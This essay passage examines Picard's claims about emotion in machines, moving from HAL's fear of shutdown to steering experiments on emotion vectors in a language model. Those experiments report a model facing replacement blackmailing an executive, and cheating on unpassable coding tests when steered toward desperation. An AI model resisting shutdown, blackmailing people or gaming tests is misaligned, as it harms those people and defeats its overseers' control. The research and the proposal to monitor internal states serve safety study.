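Picard answered Sloman in the same issue of *AI Magazine*. He had criticized much more than the logic of her argument. According to Del Pin's *Resenha do livro Affective computing, de Rosalind Picard* (2020), Sloman found her definitions of emotion ambiguous and thin, and he asked how her approach could handle emotions with no measurable bodily sign. He also thought she paid too little attention to language, since people express much of what they feel in words.

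Picard's reply addressed the complaint about the body. Alvarado and colleagues cite it for the point that emotional experience includes much more than the bodily changes she was trying to measure. They add that even guilt, which Sloman had offered as an emotion without a bodily component, comes with a stress response. So Picard had not reduced emotion to bodily changes, and some of the emotions Sloman considered bodiless may have bodily signs. Neither point supports the claim that intelligent machines need emotion, because a machine might detect guilt perfectly without needing to have it.

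Her 2003 article does not cite Sloman, but parts of it are relevant to the same complaints. Picard describes an experiment in which her team recorded one person's muscle activity, skin conductance, pulse and breathing over several weeks. Their program was right 81% of the time about which of eight emotions the person was experiencing, compared with 12.5% for guessing. She warns that this does not mean computers can recognise emotions with 80% accuracy, because the program only had to choose from a list of eight. She also suggests that a computer able to hold a conversation could make up for poor sensors by occasionally asking how things are going, which partly addresses Sloman's point about language.

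### Aeroplanes do not flap their wings

The article replies to a series of criticisms that Eva Hudlicka, who builds computer models of emotion, wrote as a devil's advocate. One criticism begins by observing that aeroplanes do not flap their wings. Hudlicka writes that people evolved to use emotion, but that it may be an evolutionary dead end or a mistake, and that it tends to cause more problems between people than it solves. She sees no need to "contaminate purely logical computers" with it.

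Picard begins with people. She says that work by Damasio, LeDoux, the psychologist Alice Isen and others has "solidly refuted" the idea that emotion is mostly a nuisance, and has supported a vital role for it in perception, memory, creativity and decisions. She thinks people underrate emotion because they notice it only when it is strong, just as they may ignore the weather until a blizzard inconveniences them. The rest of the time, emotion is still present and usually guides thought helpfully. She adds that the purpose of affective computing was to make machines more effective, not to make them look more emotional.

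Damasio's evidence about decisions is not strong enough to justify the phrase "solidly refuted." But Picard does not need much evidence to answer Hudlicka, because the view that emotion does people more harm than good is extreme.

She then accepts the point about aeroplanes. Every intelligent creature we know of has emotion, she says, but this "does not mean that intelligence requires emotion". Machines may have a better way to do some of what emotion does for people. The wheel, for example, moves things from place to place, though no animal has an exact equivalent. She suggests that there could be an alien life form that is intelligent "without having anything like emotion".

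Picard had already limited her claim in *Affective Computing for HCI* (1999), which said that not all computers need emotional abilities and that some are fine as rigid tools. That remark was about simple machines, so it is compatible with the view that a truly intelligent machine would need emotion. The 2003 concession is about intelligence itself. The phrase "emotion-like mechanisms" doesn't make the 1997 claim consistent with that concession, because her imagined alien has nothing even *like* emotion.

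Even with this concession, something still has to do the jobs that emotion does in people. A vehicle with wheels has no legs but still has to move, and a machine without emotion would still need some way to direct its attention and avoid harmful choices. The comparison with flight also suggests that one mechanism need not do every job. A bird's wings provide both lift and thrust, while an aeroplane gets lift from fixed wings and thrust from engines. Human emotion marks options as good or bad, interrupts what a person is doing and shows other people how that person feels. Engineers could give these jobs to separate parts of a machine and leave out any it did not need.

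By the end of the article, Picard recommends emotion as a design option. She writes that some machines will not need any emotional abilities and others might be better with a few. Designers can keep building computers that ignore emotion, or they can "take the risk" of building ones that recognise it, communicate it and perhaps even "have" it, at least in the ways that help with decisions. Engineers can test this by building both kinds of machine and comparing how well they work.

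## What would emotion-like mechanisms do in an AI system's goals and decisions?

Picard gave her specification in a 2003 book chapter, *What Does It Mean for a Computer to "Have" Emotions?* She divided emotion into four components, which engineers could build separately:

- **Emotional appearance:** the machine looks or sounds as if it has an emotion.
- **Several levels of emotion generation:** some emotions come from fast, automatic reactions and others from slower reasoning about events.
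- **Emotional experience:** the machine is aware of its own emotional state, and perhaps feels it.
- **Mind-body interactions:** an emotion changes how the machine thinks and acts, and the state of its body affects its emotions.

The appearance of emotion is the easiest part to build and matters least for decisions. Sony's robot dog Aibo looked happy when its owner came home and sad when its owner scolded it, but Picard explains in MIT School of Engineering's *Can we make robots that experience emotions?* that the dog was only following a program. She seriously doubts that machines will ever feel emotion.

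Her claim about decisions therefore depends on the other two components. Something in the machine has to generate emotional states, and those states have to change what it does. *Robot in Society* (Breazeal, 1999) describes such a robot, whose synthetic emotions biased its attention, motivation, behaviour, learning and expressive movements. An emotion in this sense affects many processes at once, rather than only rating a single option.

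### Machine pain

Picard's design for machine "pain" is a warning that the machine cannot switch off, but that greater goals or its designer can override. A rescue robot with an overheating joint, for example, would normally stop moving the joint, but it could carry on long enough to pull someone out of a fire, with the warning still active. If the robot could silence the warning, it might do so whenever the warning interfered with a task, and wreck the joint on a routine job.

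On HRI Podcast's *The Sad Robot* (2022), Picard put pain in the broader category of affect rather than among typical emotions, and said that theorists have not classically studied it as an emotion.

Breazeal's later robot, which had warnings against harmful movements, shows why someone might want a machine to protect itself. The robot was one of a kind and hard to repair, so protecting itself was also what its operators wanted. Self-protection can conflict with operators' wishes when the threat to a machine is a person trying to switch it off.

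### HAL and the off switch

In *2001: A Space Odyssey*, HAL becomes afraid of disconnection and kills all but one of the crew. In the novel, HAL is also torn between telling the truth and concealing it. Picard took the story as a serious warning in her 1995 report. She asked in a footnote whether a computer should have emotional autonomy if it could "put its self-preservation above human life" and harm people who tried to modify or discontinue it. She also suggested that computers with the power to kill should either have no emotions or have to pass tests like those pilots take.

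The override in Picard's design for pain only partly answers that worry. A designer who can overrule the pain warning keeps some control. But when the machine's own "greater goals" overrule it, the machine still makes the judgement, and those goals might include a mission it can complete only if it survives. An override reserved for designers also might not have helped HAL's crew, who did not design it. For people to stay in control, whoever is responsible for the machine at the time must be able to shut it down, and the machine must not be able to prevent them.

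Picard did not think fixed rules could guarantee safe behavior, because rules such as Asimov's laws can conflict. She quoted Cytowic's view that the ability to judge valence and salience makes a creature more flexible and intelligent, but also "unpredictable and even creative". So the ability she wanted machines to use in making decisions might also make them harder to control. Any system that learns, emotional or not, can do things its designers did not expect.

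By 1998 Picard was defending HAL a little, telling Durham that it misbehaves only after emotional stress causes a malfunction. This suggests that emotions are not themselves the defect. She was still cautious about giving machines emotions because she wasn't sure anyone could ever guarantee the benefits without the harms.

Her most practical proposal was that people should be able to observe any internal emotional states that engineers give computers. She argued that the story would not have worked if the crew had seen HAL's fear as soon as HAL learned of their plan to turn it off. People would have to read the machine's internal state, not just its facial expression, because a machine could display one emotion while another guided its behaviour. That is easy if a programmer has written a variable called "fear", but much harder if the machine has learned its own internal states.

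### A value function for the gambling task

The nearest engineering equivalent to what Picard wanted is a value function, a learned estimate of how much future reward a situation or action will bring. The gambling task gives a simple example. Let *V* be a learner's estimate of what one card from a deck is worth, and *r* the net result of the card it has just drawn. After each card, the learner updates its estimate:

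V ← V + α(r − V)

The part in brackets is the prediction error, the difference between what the learner got and what it expected. The learning rate, α, sets how far each error moves the estimate. Suppose α is 0.1, both estimates start at zero, and the learner draws ten cards from deck B, which loses money overall, and ten from deck D, which makes money. Deck B's big loss comes on the ninth card and deck D's smaller one on the tenth.

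| Cards drawn from each deck | Estimate for B | Estimate for D |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | $0 |
| 1 | $10 | $5 |
| 8 | $57 | $28 |
| 9 | −$64 | $31 |
| 10 | −$47 | $8 |

For the first eight cards, B looks better because it pays $100 a card and D pays $50. The ninth card from B pays $100 but costs $1,250, so *r* is −$1,150 and B's estimate drops from $57 to −$64. A learner that picks the deck with the higher estimate would now choose D. If B's big loss had come first, its estimate would have fallen to −$115 and the learner would never have preferred it. This fits the finding that the order of the cards strongly affects patients' choices.

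One weakness of the rule is that if the learner kept trying B, a run of $100 wins would gradually make the deck look attractive again. The learner can avoid this by weighting all its results equally, which after ten cards gives the true values of −$25 a card for B and $25 for D. Psychologists have developed more realistic models of how people play, and *BioLLMAgent* (2026) cites several, including the Outcome-Representation Learning model.

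Most tasks also require a learner to judge situations whose rewards come later. It can do this by including the value of the next situation in its prediction error:

δ = r + γV(next situation) − V(current situation)

γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The learner adds αδ to its estimate for the current situation. Over many attempts, these updates pass information about a reward back to the steps that led to it.

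### Does this confirm Picard's claim?

The learner's estimates do much of what somatic markers are supposed to do. They come from past outcomes, mark each option as good or bad, and are ready before the next choice. The learner has no body or feelings, and nothing in the program is called an emotion.

Picard might say that this is the kind of emotion-like mechanism she meant. In 1995 she wrote that surprisingly many computer models implicitly took account of what she called the limbic response. One of her examples was backpropagation, a method of training neural networks that works out how much each connection contributed to an error. Paul Werbos, who developed it, said he had been trying to turn into mathematics Freud's idea that emotional energy flows backwards from an outcome to whatever caused it.

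But Sloman's dilemma about definitions applies here too. If a value function or backpropagation counts as an emotion-like mechanism, engineers had met Picard's requirement before she stated it. Gerald Tesauro's TD-Gammon, for example, had learned to play strong backgammon with a value function by 1992. Her claim would then be true, but it would give engineers no reason to build anything new. If a value function doesn't count, the learner is a small counterexample to her claim, because it learns to avoid a losing deck without an emotion-like mechanism.

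The claim is more interesting if "emotion-like" means something between a value function and a human emotion. A value function rates situations as good or bad, but it doesn't detect emergencies, interrupt other tasks or direct attention. The gambling task requires none of these functions, because the player has only four options and nothing else to do, but an agent running a warehouse might need all of them. Engineers could then test whether one system that adjusts attention, priorities and learning together works better than several separate ones.

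### Sutskever's comparison

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, discussed emotions and value functions with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025, in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. He recalled reading about a man who stopped feeling emotion after brain damage. The man was still articulate and did fine on tests, but he took hours to choose his socks and made very bad financial decisions. This sounds like Elliot, though Sutskever didn't name him. Sutskever's claim that the man felt no emotion goes further than the evidence from Damasio's patients, who still reacted when they lost money.

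Patel was the first to suggest that the man had lost something like a value function. Sutskever agreed that the machine-learning equivalent of emotion "should be some kind of a value function thing", but he didn't think there was a great analogy, because value functions were not then prominent in AI practice. Later he said that emotions might modulate the human value function in a way evolution had built in. If so, a machine with a good value function may still lack something, whereas it would already have what it needs if emotions were themselves the value function.

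Sutskever was mainly interested in training. A language model may take thousands of steps on a problem before its answer is graded, and under the simplest method it learns nothing until then. A value function can signal a mistake earlier, just as a chess player who loses a piece can know the move was bad before the game ends.

He then said that whatever people can do with a value function, they "can do without, just more slowly". This counts against the idea that value functions are necessary, at least for training. Picard's argument is about making decisions in limited time, when deciding too slowly can be no better than not deciding. But what counts as too slow depends on the task and the available computing power, so her argument supports a claim about efficiency better than one about intelligence in general.

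Sutskever also wondered whether pretraining, in which models learn to predict huge amounts of mostly human writing, could give them whatever the man had lost. He thought it was possible but not obvious. Researchers have since found signals inside language models that look like values and emotions.

### What researchers have found inside language models

*Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a small set of "dopamine neurons" whose activity encodes prediction errors. The researchers split a model's answer to a problem into paragraphs. At the end of each paragraph, they had the model finish the answer many times to estimate its chance of being correct. The prediction error was positive if the paragraph raised that chance and negative if it lowered it. They then trained a probe, a simple program that reads a network's internal activity, to predict these errors.

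A probe can show that a model contains some information without showing that the model uses it. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a probe may identify emotions accurately, but that changing the activity it reads might not change the emotion in the text. Researchers have to intervene on a representation to find out what it does.

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, computed an "emotion vector", a pattern of internal activity, for each of 171 emotions in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They asked the model to write stories about characters feeling each emotion, without naming it. For each emotion, they averaged the model's internal activity over the stories and subtracted the average for all the emotions. They could then add the vector to the model's activity or subtract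 it, which researchers call steering.

One experiment tested the model's preferences by having it choose between pairs of activities from a list of 64. From these choices, the researchers gave each activity an Elo score, the kind of rating chess players have. The scores ranged from 583 for helping someone defraud elderly people to 2,465 for being trusted with something important. Adding the "blissful" vector while the model read about an activity raised that activity's score by an average of 212 points, and adding the "hostile" vector lowered it by 303.

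In another experiment, which resembles HAL's story, the model played an AI assistant at a company and learned from emails that another system would soon replace it and that the executive in charge of the change was having an affair. The researchers used an early version of the model because the final version too often recognised the scenario as a test. Without steering, this version blackmailed the executive in 22% of trials. Steering it slightly towards "desperate" raised the rate to 72%, and steering it equally towards "calm" lowered it to 0%.

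Other emotions had more complicated effects. Pushing the model towards either happiness or sadness reduced blackmail, so the effect did not depend on valence alone. Reducing nervousness led to more blackmail, with fewer moral reservations in the model's reasoning. When pushed strongly towards anger, the model told the whole company about the affair and so lost its leverage.

The researchers also gave the model seven programming tasks with tests that no honest solution could pass. The model could admit this or cheat, for example by writing code that worked only on the test cases. As they steered the model from strongly against "desperate" to strongly towards it, its cheating rate rose from about 5% to about 70%.

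These experiments give good evidence that emotion representations can change a model's behaviour, but not that the model needs them to decide well. Steering mostly changed whether the model behaved ethically, and a model that blackmails someone may be pursuing its goal competently. A closer parallel to Damasio's patients would be to remove the representations and see whether the model's decisions got worse.

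The experiments matter more for Picard's proposal about observable states. In a programming task, steering the model towards desperation made it cheat more, but its text showed no clear sign of desperation, so someone who read only its written reasoning could have missed the danger. Sofroniew and colleagues suggest monitoring emotion vectors while a model is in use, so that a surge of desperation or anger could trigger a human review. They also warn that training a model not to express negative emotions might teach it to hide them, which Picard said machines should not be able to do.

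### Are these representations emotions?

Sofroniew and colleagues call what they found "functional emotions" and don't claim that Claude feels anything. In *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, Goldenberg and Gross (2026) say even that term goes too far. They think an emotion must reorganise how a system works over a period of time, as fear narrows a person's attention, speeds up decisions and prepares the person to act, though they don't require a body or conscious feeling. In their view, Claude's emotion vectors affect its output much as any other feature of the context would.

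Goldenberg and Gross are right that the vectors do not behave like a lasting mood. Sofroniew and colleagues found that the vectors mostly track whichever emotion is relevant to the next few words, whether it belongs to the assistant, the user or a character in a story. But Goldenberg and Gross are too quick to say that there is no narrowing of attention. Although the network's computation has a fixed structure, as they point out, what a language model attends to within it changes with the model's internal activity. Steering could therefore change the model's attention, and researchers could measure whether it does.

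Much of the other work on steering tests emotional expression rather than decisions. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) measures how strongly the target emotion became active and reports effects in all nine models tested. *Emotions Where Art Thou* (2025) reports shifts in the emotional tone of text in several languages. According to *Can Induced Emotion Bias LLM Behaviors in Sequential Decision Making?* (2026), researchers still have largely not explored whether emotion's effects on human decisions carry over to AI agents that make a series of choices.

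Glover (2026), in *The Echo Amplifies the Knowledge*, tried to build something like a somatic marker. He recorded the emotional part of a small language model's activity during an experience, then added some of it back, as an "echo", when a similar situation came up. On a simplified gambling task, the model made good choices 52% of the time with a written description of its past experiences, and 80% with both the description and the echo. With the echo alone, it made good choices 22% of the time, which was not significantly better than with no memory.

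Glover sees this as a replication of Damasio's main finding, with the description-only model in the role of the patient. The test is clever, and it does show an emotional signal helping a model act on information it already has. But this model had only a billion parameters, which is very small by current standards, and it did poorly even when given the facts. A stronger model might use the description well enough without the echo.

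In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, Marks and Vollberg (2026) found that larger models can choose well without relying on the feelings they report. They asked models to rate how winning or losing sums between £0.20 and £12 would feel, and to choose between a sure amount and a gamble. Eight of the nine models trained as assistants gave gains stronger ratings than equal losses when they rated outcomes one at a time, but this imbalance largely disappeared from their choices. Five of the nine took the gamble at least 94% of the time when it was worth more on average than the sure amount, and no more than 10% of the time when it was worth less.

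The models' ratings of how outcomes would feel did not reliably predict their choices better than the amounts of money did. So the feelings a language model describes may have little effect on its decisions. This doesn't rule out an internal emotion-like process, because a model's answers about feelings may not reflect what happens inside it.

### High test scores and everyday mistakes

The performance of language models might seem to test Picard's claim more directly. Sutskever told Patel he was puzzled that models did so well on hard tests and still made basic mistakes in ordinary work. For example, a user asks a model to fix a bug, and the model introduces a second one. When the user points this out, the model brings back the first, and it can keep alternating between the two.

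Repeating a mistake like this looks a little like how Damasio's patients kept choosing from the losing decks. But Sutskever suggested explanations that don't involve emotion. Reinforcement learning may make models too narrowly focused. Developers may also choose training tasks that resemble the tests. If models generalise poorly, this would raise their scores without helping much on other tasks.

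Sutskever compared models to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best. Another student practises for only 100 hours, also does very well, and will probably have the better career. He said the second student has the "it" factor. That factor could include a sense of what matters, but it need not come from emotion.

How a model's successes and failures bear on Picard's claim depends on what counts as emotion-like. If a learned sense of which steps are promising is enough, a model that solves hard problems probably has one, so its success isn't evidence of how a machine without one would do. Its mistakes would show that having one doesn't guarantee good judgement. If emotion requires the lasting, system-wide changes that Goldenberg and Gross describe, and language models lack them, each hard problem a model solves is evidence that a machine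 can do that kind of work without emotion. Someone could still blame the everyday mistakes on the lack of these changes, but they would have to build the changes into a model and show that it made fewer such mistakes.
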